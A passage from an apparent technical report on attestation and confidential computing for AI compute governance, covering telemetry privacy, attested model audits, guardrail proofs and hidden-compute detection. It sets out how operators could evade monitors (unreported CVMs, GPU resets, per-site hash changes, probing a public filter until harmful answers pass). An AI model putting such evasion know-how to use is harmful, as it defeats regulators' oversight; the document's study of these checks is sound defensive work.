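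A report with a small bit budget can still do harm. Three bits are enough to identify one model from a list of eight. Rahman and Tajdari's five-second windows contain 45 readings, or 360 bits at 8 bits each, and that was enough to recognise training. Even one bit is too much if it reveals, for example, whether the hospital group is treating a particular politician. Together, the answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility among a million.

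### Rounding, delay, pooling and noise

If a report reveals too much, the chip or a verifier can make it less precise before the regulator sees it. Each method hides some things better than others, and most make cheating harder to detect.

Moderately coarser readings do little to protect the tenant. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in 256 of their power readings, their classifier was almost as accurate. The remaining 39,000 readings a second still captured frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles a second, which included most of the useful signal. Rahman and Tajdari's result shows that even one reading a second can be enough when it covers several signals. To hide whether a GPU is training, the report would have to average over much longer periods, perhaps hours, and then the regulator couldn't recognise training from the pattern either.

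Rounding a compute total is more useful, but the rounding errors can add up. If each GPU reported its daily total to the nearest 10% of its maximum, a tenant could leave work equal to as much as 5% of that maximum unreported every day. For 800 H100s over a year, that comes to about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of a 10²⁵ limit. The chip can avoid most of this error by keeping an exact running total since the start of the year and rounding only the number it reports. The error in the reported total then never exceeds half a rounding step, however many reports the chip sends.

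Delaying a report protects facts that lose their value with time, though it doesn't remove any information. Six months after a product launch, a rise in the AI company's customer traffic is less sensitive. But the regulator also gets the data late. All 2,000 GPUs together could do 10²⁵ operations in about five months, so with a six-month delay the training run would be over before the regulator saw the first day's data.

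Pooling replaces the readings from many GPUs with one average. Suppose the AI company serves customers on all 800 GPUs, and each GPU's utilisation varies independently by about 20 percentage points from second to second. These variations mostly cancel out, so the average varies by only 0.7 points and doesn't show individual customers' activity. But the GPUs in a large training run usually work in step. If each one alternates between 90% and 30%, so does the average, and the training cycle stays visible. Pooling therefore hides customers better than it hides large training runs, which is roughly what the regulator and the tenants should want.

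Reporting only the average use across a pool of GPUs hides small runs. If eight GPUs went from 50% to full use, the average would rise by half a percentage point, which is less than its normal variation. This hardly matters for a limit of 10²⁵ operations, because eight H100s would need about a century to reach it. But they could reach 10²³ in a year, so pooling would be a poor choice for a limit that low. Pooling doesn't hide the daily rise and fall in the AI company's business. Sharing a pool with other tenants would help hide the hospital group's workload, but whoever calculates the average would normally see each GPU's readings first.

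Adding random noise to every reading does little to hide the workload, because an observer can average out most of the noise. Suppose the chip adds a random error of typically 20 percentage points to the utilisation it reports each second. Over a day of 86,400 readings, the errors almost cancel out, leaving an error of about 0.07 points in the average. The same method works on any pattern that repeats. A ten-second training step repeats 8,640 times a day, and averaging those repetitions would reduce the error at each point in the step to about 0.2 points. The regulator could still learn the same thing, but with more work.

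Adding noise to a single daily total hides more but causes false alarms. If a tenant may use at most 50% of its capacity and uses 40%, a typical error of 5 points would push its reported figure over the limit on about eight days a year. A tenant that used 60% would appear to comply on about as many days. The regulator could average a month of reports to reduce the error to less than one point, but that would also remove most of the privacy the noise gives the tenant.

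For the compute limit in the example, a running total across each tenant's GPUs, rounded once a month, seems the best compromise. It would show how much each tenant computed, but not what it computed or at what time of day. It would not help a regulator catch a forbidden training run in its first week.

### What a software hash reveals

A hash in a report can identify a program to anyone who already has a copy, though nobody can calculate the program from the hash alone. The hash of a CVM's starting image is the same wherever that image runs, so a regulator could collect public images, calculate their hashes and look for them in its reports.

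Software that is easier to audit is also easier to identify from its hash. Gloria Z recommends reproducible builds, in which everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, and public logs of released versions. Companies that offer private AI services want users to recognise their hashes, but the hospital group may not. If its hash matched a public program for analysing breast scans, the regulator would learn what the 200 GPUs were for. Anyone who obtained the report would also learn of any known security flaw in that version.

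The hash of the AI company's private image would match no known image at first. But if a copy leaked two years later, or an inspector examined one, anyone with old reports could find out where and when the company had used it. Hashing the model weights has the same weakness, and a model with public weights can be identified immediately.

A regulator could use a hash to link sites even if it didn't recognize the hash. If the same one appeared on 400 GPUs in Johor and 400 at another site, the regulator could guess that they had the same tenant, even if pseudonyms hid the chips' identities. It could also see how fast the tenant was growing and how often it updated its software. BIS might welcome this, because its rule adds up the computing power that a covered company rents at linked sites. But a company that wanted to avoid the rule could get a different hash at each site by changing one file,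 so this tracking works best on tenants that aren't trying to hide.

The hash also becomes more distinctive as it covers more of the software. Gloria Z argues that it must include every setting that affects how the program behaves, or a tenant could change that behaviour without changing the hash. Those settings may be unique to one tenant. If they also differ between sites, the hashes will differ too, which makes the tenant harder to track, but somebody must then approve each version separately.

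A tenant can prevent matching by hashing the program's hash together with a secret random number. If the tenant used a new number for each report, the regulator couldn't recognise the program or track it across reports. The tenant could reveal the number later to prove what it had been running, but until then the regulator couldn't check whether the program was on an approved list.

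## Can compliance be checked without showing the workload?

The reports described so far give the regulator data to draw its own conclusions from, and that data can also reveal things the regulator has no reason to know. Instead, the regulator and the AI company could agree on a checking program that examines the company's model and data inside a TEE and outputs only a signed result.

### How the check works

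Suppose the regulator wants to know how often the AI company's model refuses dangerous requests. The company won't hand over the weights, and the regulator won't hand over its test questions. They could proceed like this:

1. Both sides review the source code of the checking program, build the machine image from it and note the image's hash.
2. The operator starts a CVM from that image, and the CPU measures the image before it runs.
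3. The program creates a key pair, checks the GPU's report and asks the CPU for a report that contains its public key and a nonce from each side.
4. Each side checks the report and compares the measurement with the hash of its own build.
5. The company then encrypts its weights so that only the program can read them, and the regulator does the same with its questions.
6. The program hashes the weights and the questions, runs the test and calculates a result, such as "refused 492 of 500".
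7. The CPU signs the result together with the hashes, and the CVM shuts down.

The regulator receives the score, the hashes and the signature. The company can read all of these before they are sent, but it never sees the questions. Both sides must withhold their secrets until step 5. If the company sent its weights earlier, an unchecked image with a back door could copy them.

The CPU can sign the result because its report has a field for the program's own data, such as a hash of the result.

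### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version at the University of Cambridge. Their protocol has three stages:

- **Preparation.** This stage is optional. A TEE converts the developer's model into a smaller version that stores each weight with fewer bits, and signs a statement that links the hashes of the two versions.
- **Audit.** The developer and the auditor send their encrypted model and test to a TEE. It runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and publishes the score.
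- **Use.** Another TEE loads the model for the public, but only if its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a signature that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

The signed statements go into a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not delete from. The published pseudocode for the audit mistakenly omits the score from the signature, which covers the hashes of the model and the test. An implementation that copied this mistake would let someone attach a different score to a valid signature. The paper's text makes clear that the signature should cover the score too.

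The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines without a GPU. It used Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters, reduced to 4 bits per weight. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), summaries of news articles (XSum) and conversations that may provoke toxic answers (ToxicChat). Schnabl and colleagues compared the enclave with two ordinary CPU machines and with an Nvidia L40S GPU that ran the model at 16 bits.

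| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

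Schnabl and colleagues report that inference in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. Their table supports the first figure, but 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary four-core CPU's cost to the GPU's. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Little of this cost comes from the protection. The enclave was only 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores, but it needed a larger machine at twice the price. The lack of a GPU matters far more. A test that produced a million tokens would cost $58 in the enclave, which any regulator could afford, but it would take more than six days, compared with under an hour and a half on the GPU.

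No accelerator ran inside the TEE, so the prototype doesn't show how well the protocol works on one. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with a confidential GPU, but they didn't test this. The small slowdowns that Asad and Grunseid measured on Blackwell GPUs suggest that the overhead would be lower than that. The prototype also doesn't show how to combine the reports of several GPUs into one result. It relies on Amazon both to build the TEE and to run the data centre, but the tenants in the example want protection from their operator.

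### Proving how someone made a model

Property attestation applies the method used to audit a finished model to any step in making or using one. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program in a TEE that hashes a step's inputs, runs the step, hashes its outputs and has the hardware sign all the hashes together. For training, the signed statement links the model's hash to the hashes of the dataset, architecture and training settings that produced it. Laminator can make similar statements about a dataset's statistics, a test score or a single answer.

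If one statement links a dataset to a model and another links the model to a test score, the regulator can connect the score to the dataset without seeing the dataset or the weights. Some facts, such as who collected the data, still need a certificate from a person or organisation the regulator trusts.

A program inside the TEE could help enforce the limit on training size without revealing the exact size of the model or its training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The program could read the parameter and token counts, calculate the total and release only the answer "below 10²⁵".

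Laminator used SGX and small models that fit on a CPU. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended it to language models, using Intel's TDX and one H100. It had to account for tampering with training data, which is often too large for protected memory. The software reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, so the operator could change a record after the software had hashed the dataset but before it used the record.

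The program hashes each record as it reads it. It treats each hash as a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Suppose three records give the numbers 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 23. The product is 105 and the remainder is 13, whatever order the program reads them in. If the operator replaces the last record with one that gives 8, the product is 120 and the remainder is 5. The program also includes each record's position in the dataset when hashing it, so swapping two records in the dataset changes the result. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime.

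Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, which adds little to training time but slows simpler work considerably. In the table, any dataset is on disk, and both times include the overhead of running in a CVM.

| Work | Without property attestation | With it | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistics of a large text collection | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
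| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| A session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Inference with a separate proof for one prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages because they divide the extra time by the total time with attestation. Even so, some of their results slightly exceed the "<11%" they claim for common operations.

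In the last case, the program spent most of the extra time hashing 15 GB of weights. At that speed, hashing a 1,000 GB model would take about half an hour, but it would only have to be done once per load.

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran their tests on one GPU, whereas the AI company trains on 800. They suggest that each machine could attest to its own share of the data and that a verifier could combine the hashes, but they leave the details to future work. For now, property attestation is better suited to fine-tuning and testing than to the large training runs that the regulator most wants to check.

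### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs can support the same kinds of statement with mathematics alone, so the regulator wouldn't have to trust a chip or its maker. But the proofs are slow to produce. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* cites about 13 minutes to prove one inference by a language model and about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG11, a small image model. Both figures come from papers published in 2024.

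In the session of 50 prompts, hardware attestation added 29 seconds, or about 0.6 seconds per answer. That is more than a thousand times faster than the cryptographic method's 13 minutes, though the models and hardware differed. Attesting the entire GPT-2 training run added 24 minutes, enough time for the cryptographic method to prove only one training step of the image model. Cryptographers keep improving these proofs, but the proofs would need an enormous speed-up to cover a large training run.

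Zero-knowledge proofs are also harder to adapt. Someone has to translate each operation into a form the proof system can handle, whereas a new property in Laminator needs only a new Python script. Multi-party computation lets two sides calculate a result jointly without showing each other their data, but the company and the regulator would have to work together online for every check. According to Duddu and colleagues, it can also require retraining the model each time.

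Asokan says Laminator can combine zero-knowledge proofs with hardware attestations. A regulator that distrusts the manufacturer could ask for a zero-knowledge proof of a small but important calculation and accept hardware attestation for the rest.

### A meter under the tenant's code

Audits and property attestations cover one operation at a time. To enforce a limit on computing, or a rule that every request must pass through a filter, the regulator needs a program that keeps running while the tenant works. It could be a thin layer between the tenant's code and the hardware.

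Researchers first built such layers to settle disputes over cloud bills, where the provider and the customer each have a reason to cheat. AccTEE, by Goltzsche and colleagues, runs the customer's program inside an SGX enclave as WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that web browsers also use. According to *Research on WebAssembly Runtimes* (2024), AccTEE counts the program's instructions, the memory it allocates and its input and output operations. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) explains that SGX hides the program from the provider, while the WebAssembly sandbox keeps the program from tampering with the host or the count. The 2cVM design uses a similar sandbox to separate several parties that share one CVM, which is closer to the regulator's situation.

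*S-FaaS* (2018) does something similar for cloud services that charge for each function a customer runs. Amazon's version bills partly by gigabyte-seconds, the amount of memory multiplied by the time in use, and customers cannot check the total themselves. S-FaaS measures resource use inside the enclave and attests to the result, without changing the hardware.

For a regulator's meter, three conditions would keep the tenant from bypassing the layer:

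- The CPU measures the layer before any tenant code arrives, so removing or changing it produces a different hash.
- The tenant's code can reach the GPU, the network and the disk only through the layer.
- The key that signs the count stays in memory that the tenant's code can't read.

The condition about access is the hardest to meet. *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* (2023) points out a weakness in AccTEE, whose compiled programs can trigger system calls (requests to the operating system) that may lead out of the sandbox. Most tenants today have administrator rights in their own CVMs and could use them to switch the layer off, so the AI company would have to give up those rights.

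AccTEE and S-FaaS also count work on a CPU. On a GPU, the layer could record each program start but not how much work the program did. If it allowed only approved GPU programs, it could calculate the work by adding up known operation counts. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, whatever numbers they contain. This would suit a company that answers customers' requests with stable software, but a research team that writes its own GPU programs would need a counter in the chip.

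The same layer can keep a policy log. Gloria Z suggests that software in the TEE record the resources that each inference run used and regularly add a summary to a transparency log. If each entry contains the hash of the one before it, nobody can remove or reorder entries in the middle without breaking the chain. Someone could still delete the latest entries, so the layer should send the latest hash to the regulator at fixed times. The entries can be counts and yes-or-no answers that don't include prompts.

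### A hash doesn't show that a program is correct

If a bug in the checking program produces a wrong result, the hardware will sign it anyway. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to "something real like an audit".

The regulator can review the source code and, if the build is reproducible, confirm that the image came from that code. Both sides must use exactly the same compiler, libraries and build scripts, so developers have to identify each of these by its hash. Gloria Z notes that few projects do this completely. Often, an outside build service instead compiles the code and signs a statement about where the image came from, but the regulator then has to trust that service too.

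A transparency log protects against a different deception, where the company shows reviewers one version of its software and runs another. If verifiers accept only images in the log, the company has to publish every version it uses. The Trusted Computing Group cautions that a log doesn't guarantee anybody has inspected the software. It also matters who keeps the log. WhatsApp's private AI service uses one maintained by another company, Cloudflare, according to NCC Group (2025).

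This works well for the checking program, which may be short enough for several experts to read in full. It works less well for the rest of the image, because the Linux kernel, the GPU driver and the AI libraries contain far more code than a regulator can review. A flaw in any of them could let the tenant alter the result.

### Settings outside the measurement

A correct program can still behave badly if someone changes its settings after the CPU has measured it. This happened in WhatsApp's service, which processes users' messages in CVMs with Nvidia GPUs. Trail of Bits' security review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

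One flaw involved environment variables, which are named settings that an operating system passes to programs. On Linux, some of these can make a program load extra code when it starts. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded files containing these variables after the measurement. According to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*, an attacker could therefore have run malicious code in the enclave without invalidating its attestation. The review also found that a hostile hypervisor could insert its own hardware description tables into the CVM, that the attestation didn't guarantee freshness, and that outsiders couldn't reproduce the images.

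Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) had required that any attempt to weaken the protection either stop the system or become publicly visible. An attempt using the environment variables would have done neither.

Designers can close such gaps by including the settings in the measurement. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, does this. The measured start command contains the hash of a configuration file, and the first program to run enforces the file's requirements. Settings that must change later could be restricted to a short list of permitted values.

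That answers the objection in principle, but the WhatsApp case shows how easily developers overlook gaps. Meta had good reason to close them and paid outside experts to look for them. A tenant trying to evade a rule would have a reason to leave one open, so the regulator needs its own experts to review the entire image and its settings.

### Code that stays secret

The AI company may also want to keep its own software secret. The regulator then can't tell whether that software sends some requests around the filter, or trains a model when the company claims it is serving customers.

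A verifier doesn't have to read the software if the measured layer prevents the software from breaking the rules. The safest secrets are those that can't run as programs, such as model weights. Weights are only numbers, and a public program can load, hash and use them without anybody reading them. Gloria Z thinks this may be enough to reconcile secrecy with auditing, but concedes that inference may be too complex to judge from a partial view.

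If the company needs to keep its code secret, a program inside the TEE could inspect it. *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* describes a trusted checker in the enclave that verifies that incoming code contains the required security annotations. A similar checker could confirm that every call to the GPU goes through the meter, but it couldn't determine what the code is for. The method therefore works much better for a chatbot built on public inference software than for a research cluster, where the regulator could learn how much computing the company did but would need another way to establish what the computing was for.

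### A named model behind a required filter

Suppose the AI company runs a chatbot on one machine with eight GPUs. The company's licence allows it to use only model A, which has passed an audit, and requires a public filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues built the part that concerns the filter. A public program, the wrapper, contains the filter and handles every message. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's agent (a language model's instructions and tools), which is kept secret. For each answer, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the question and the answer.

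In their tests, verification caught every change to the filter's code, the signed report or the answer. Filtering and answering took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, and each signature added about a tenth of a second. The language model ran on an outside company's servers, so the signature proved that the filter ran but not which weights produced the answer. To prove that too, the AI company would have to run the model inside the CVM and add the weight check from Attestable Audits.

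With both parts in place, these messages would pass between the parties:

| Message | Route | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A random number | Regulator to CVM, through the company | Anyone on the way; it reveals nothing |
| 2. The CPU's report and the eight GPUs' reports, with the random number, the wrapper's hash and its public keys | CVM to the company and to the regulator's verifier, encrypted | The company and the verifier |
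| 3. The key to model A's weights | Company to CVM, encrypted | The company and the wrapper |
| 4. The weights | Storage to CVM, encrypted | The company and the wrapper |
| 5. A prompt | Customer to CVM, encrypted | The customer and the wrapper |
| 6. The filtered answer, signed | CVM to customer, encrypted | The customer and the wrapper |
| 7. A monthly statement: "only model A, every message filtered", with a new random number from the regulator | CVM to regulator, through the company, signed and encrypted for both | The company and the regulator |

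After message 4, the wrapper hashes the weights and stops if they aren't model A's. It signs the answers and the monthly statement with a key that the CPU's report attested in message 2, so the hardware doesn't have to produce a new report each time. Laminator uses the same shortcut. Asokan reports that a full attestation for every answer added between 39% and 3,955% to the running time of Laminator's small models, while signing with an attested key added at most 1.17%.

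The operator carries all these messages but sees only ciphertext, its timing and its size. Size can reveal something about an answer, because longer answers produce longer ciphertexts. Trail of Bits listed this as one of the issues in WhatsApp's service. The wrapper could pad all answers to a few standard lengths.

If the company removed the filter, the wrapper's hash would change and the verifier would reject the report. If it restarted the machine with other software for a week, the wrapper's log would have a gap. It could also send customers to a different machine with an unfiltered model. Customers' apps would detect this if they checked the signatures, but a customer who wanted unfiltered answers could use an app that didn't check them. The monthly statement covers only these eight of the company's 800 GPUs.

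Even on the eight GPUs, the statement doesn't mean that the chatbot is safe. When Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used public filter, it caught only 54% of the unsafe messages. The filter also has to be public so that others can check its hash, which means a dishonest company could test instructions against it until some get harmful answers through.

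## Can attestation account for all the work a chip does?

The monthly statement from the AI company's chatbot doesn't cover the company's other 792 GPUs, or what the chatbot's own eight GPUs did before the CVM started. To rule out a forbidden training run, the regulator needs completeness, meaning reports that leave out no work.

Attestation can miss some of the work that chips do, even when every report the regulator receives is true. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second CVM that runs a different model or skips the monitoring. Neither CVM can detect the other, so neither can report it. On H100s in CC-On, the second CVM would need a different GPU, or the same one at another time. The operator could also reset a GPU into CC-Off between two tenants and use it as an ordinary chip, or own undeclared machines from which nobody would request a report.

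None of this exposes the hospital group's records. Unreported machines also don't affect some governance claims, such as that a particular GPU is in Johor or that a model refused 492 of 500 requests. But a single unreported machine can make it false that a company ran "only" model A, did "no" training or used "at most" 12 million TPP, and most of what regulators want to know takes this form.

### How much a small gap allows

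In June 2026, Gloria Z, a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated how much computation a company could do with a small unreported share of a data centre. A site with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the peak speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers), does 10¹⁹ operations a second in total. If 1% of this is missing from the declarations, the hidden work is 10¹⁷ operations a second, which adds up to 10²⁴ operations after 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. That total is the "strict threshold" in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

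At a more realistic 40% of peak, the same 1% would take 289 days.

| Hidden share of 10,000 GPUs | 10²⁴ at peak speed | 10²⁴ at 40% of peak | 10²⁵ at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 116 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 0.1% | 3.2 years | 7.9 years | 79 years |

At 40% of peak, about 80 hidden GPUs would reach 10²⁴ operations in a year. To prevent this, the regulator would have to account for more than 99% of the site. The site with 2,000 GPUs and a limit of 10²⁵ is much easier to police, because the operator would have to hide 800 of them to reach the limit in a year. A regulator that oversees a million GPUs has a harder task, because 1% of them could in principle do 10²⁴ operations in three days, although GPUs spread across many sites would be hard to use for a single training run.

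The hidden 1% could be 100 GPUs working all year, or all 10,000 working for 14 minutes a day. A check that finds the 100 GPUs could easily miss 14 minutes of hidden work a day on every GPU.

### What could narrow the gap

The proposed remedies detect different kinds of unreported work:

| Remedy | What it can detect | What it adds to others' view of tenants | Does it work with existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
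| Signed count of resets and mode changes | Sessions that nobody reported | The regulator sees roughly how often a GPU changed hands | No; new firmware might be enough |
| Signed count of operations | More work than the reports account for | The regulator sees how busy each GPU was | No; a trustworthy version probably needs a new chip design |
| Memory and timing challenges | A busy GPU that someone declared idle | The regulator sees whether a GPU was busy when challenged | Yes, but untested in CC-On |
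| Power and network meters | Large undeclared jobs and sites | The regulator sees when tenants work; the operator learns nothing new | Yes |
| Recomputation | False or inflated declarations | The regulator sees a match or a mismatch | Yes, for jobs on up to eight GPUs |
| FlexHEG, a separate processor that monitors the GPU | Unreported work on any GPU that has one | The regulator sees an agreed result, but the extra processor may read everything | Partly, with a new network card; the full version needs new hardware |

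### Counting inside the chip

The most direct remedy is a set of counters that only go up. At every reset, the chip would add one to a stored number and record the mode it entered. It would also keep a running total of its operations, and sign all of this along with its usual measurements.

Suppose the regulator has reports from a GPU's sessions 41 and 43 but none from session 42. Someone may have used the GPU in session 42 without reporting it. The regulator could work out how much work is missing from the GPU's running total of operations. If the total rose by 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day and software inside the attested CVMs accounts for 3.3 × 10¹⁹, about 3% of the work is unexplained. The regulator would have to check every GPU, because otherwise the operator could put the hidden work on unchecked GPUs.

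The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic, but they don't produce trustworthy evidence. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers them the weakest basis for a meter, because firmware can access them and Nvidia built them for debugging. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the readings.

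A reset counter needs only a few bytes of memory that survive a power cut, but counting operations securely is harder. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up only 0.5% of an H100's transistors. On-chip meters of this kind don't yet have working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the feature.

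CC-On already provides a partial substitute for the reset counter. Only one CVM can use the GPU at a time, and a reset destroys the keys that the CVM and GPU share. If approved software in the CVM confirms that it has the same session with the GPU on the last day of March as on the first, nobody else should have used that GPU in between. This works for a tenant that rents for months, but it leaves a gap whenever the tenant changes. It also doesn't cover the 1,000 GPUs that the operator kept, which may not have a CVM at all.

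### Memory and timing challenges

A GPU that has to solve a demanding puzzle quickly has less capacity for other work. Monfared and colleagues tested four such puzzles on two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the older T4. They wanted a method that works even if the regulator can trust neither the host nor the GPU's firmware, so the puzzles are ordinary programs and the challenger times the answers.

| Puzzle | What the GPU has to do | What a late answer suggests |
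|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try random inputs until one produces a sufficiently small hash | Other work is using the memory or the general-purpose cores |
| Verifiable delay function | Calculate long chains of squares, where each step needs the previous result | Other work is using the general-purpose cores |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large tables of random numbers | Other work is using the tensor cores, as AI models do |
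| Memory residency | Hash a large block of random data that should be in the GPU's own memory | Something else has pushed the data out |

The challenger can check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. It multiplies the claimed product by a random column of numbers, multiplies the same column by the two original matrices in turn, and compares the results. For the matrices used in the H100 tests, which had 32,768 rows and columns, five rounds of this check take about 2,000 times less work than the multiplication. A wrong product would pass all five rounds at most about once in 32 attempts.

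The first three puzzles took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU. In the proof-of-work test on the T4, a model using 2 GB of memory caused a moderate delay, and a model using 9 GB caused a longer delay.

The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and sent challenges with fresh nonces at unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart. When the data was in the host's memory instead of the GPU's, the response took over 350 milliseconds longer. Loading a model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the data out of the GPU, which also delayed the response noticeably.

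The first three puzzles run continuously, so they use extra power, and most of them noticeably slow the tenant's work. The memory test uses almost no power between challenges, but it occupies most of the GPU's 80 GB. This makes it a poor check on rented GPUs but a promising one for GPUs the operator says are idle. A small job could still fit in the remaining 20 GB, so the regulator should also send an occasional matrix puzzle.

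Gloria Z suggests using the declared model's weights for the memory test instead of random data. This would waste no memory and would also reveal whether the company had swapped the model. But a program in another TEE would need a copy of the weights to check the answers without giving the weights to the regulator.

These results are preliminary. Monfared and colleagues don't set a time limit that separates honest answers from suspicious ones or calculate how often such a limit would fail. They discuss confidential computing but report no measurements with CC-On. In that mode the host can't start a puzzle on a tenant's GPU, so the tenant's software would have to run it.

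Another GPU of the same model could also answer in place of the one the regulator meant to test. The regulator can identify the GPU model from small rounding differences, but not the individual chip. A signature wouldn't help, because an H100 signs any nonce it receives, whether or not it solved the puzzle. The regulator could challenge all 2,000 GPUs at once. The operator would then need an undeclared spare GPU for each busy one.

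### Power and network meters

Meters outside the machines don't depend on the GPUs' firmware or the tenants' cooperation, and they are good at detecting large discrepancies. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts, and 100 hidden ones add 70 kilowatts. A change in the weather could easily alter the power used for cooling by that much. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That averages 150 kilowatts, or about 2% of the power for those 10,000 GPUs.

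Metering each machine's power would help considerably. If the operator declared eight GPUs idle while they drew 5 kilowatts, something would be wrong. But even a perfect power meter would probably miss a forbidden job run in place of a declared one, since the GPUs would have been busy anyway.

Ansari considers coarse power monitoring possible today, but says power alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or other heavy computing. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rates for power-based detection of training. The 3% that Rahman and Tajdari measured came from several readings on individual GPUs, so it doesn't show how well a building's electricity meter would do.

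Network meters can reveal training that spans several machines, even if the traffic is encrypted. For example, a hundred hidden GPUs working together could produce traffic that no declared job explains. Newer training methods weaken this check because they require much less communication between machines. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

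Only the regulator would learn anything new about the tenants from these meters. It could limit what it learns by having a trusted device compare the readings with the declarations and report only mismatches. The regulator would also need its own meters, or seals on the operator's meters, because the operator controls the building.

### Doing some of the work again

An operator could hide work by exaggerating the rest. For example, it could declare that 100 GPUs answered customers' questions all day when the questions took only half a day. Recomputation is a check on such declarations. Gloria Z describes a version that uses CVMs, and a full check could go like this:

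1. The tenant's software hashes the inputs, model and outputs of each job, and combines the hashes into a single hash.
2. The regulator receives the combined hash immediately, so nobody can change the entries later.
3. The regulator picks some jobs at random.
4. A second CVM with the same model of GPU receives the original inputs and weights in encrypted form, checks them against the hashes and does the work again.
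5. It compares the output and the running time with the declaration, and tells the regulator whether they match.

The software computes the combined hash with a Merkle tree, hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. The tenant can later prove that a particular job was in the tree without revealing the other jobs.

The number of jobs to repeat depends on how small a fraud the regulator wants to catch. If 1% of 100,000 declared jobs are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the regulator needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures apply if the jobs are equally large. If they aren't, the regulator should sample larger jobs more often.

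Recomputation can't find undeclared jobs, but if the verified jobs kept the GPUs busy for 98% of the month, at most 2% of the time was left for anything else. Comparing time works better than comparing operations, because a training run with no hidden work might still use only 40% of a GPU's peak speed. Comparing operations would then suggest that 60% was available for hidden work.

Gloria Z also describes a gateway that carries all of the site's traffic. The auditor picks encrypted packets at random, and the company has to prove that each belongs to a declared job. This could catch an unreported chatbot while it was serving customers, but it might not catch a training run until someone moved the finished model off the site.

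Long training runs are harder to repeat. Ansari describes a proposal by Shavit in which firmware saves and hashes the model's weights from time to time, and inspectors then repeat a randomly chosen stretch between two saved versions. Repeating that stretch would still require many GPUs or a lot of time. Tiny rounding differences can also grow during training, so the inspectors would have to decide how closely the results must match.

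Recomputation reveals little to the regulator, but tenants have to keep their inputs until the regulator has chosen its sample. The hospital group might therefore have to store some patient data longer than it otherwise would.

### A second processor on the data path

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would move the accounting to a separate device. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting each accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a small, openly designed processor that enforces agreed rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this device the guarantee processor and compares ways of connecting it to the accelerator.

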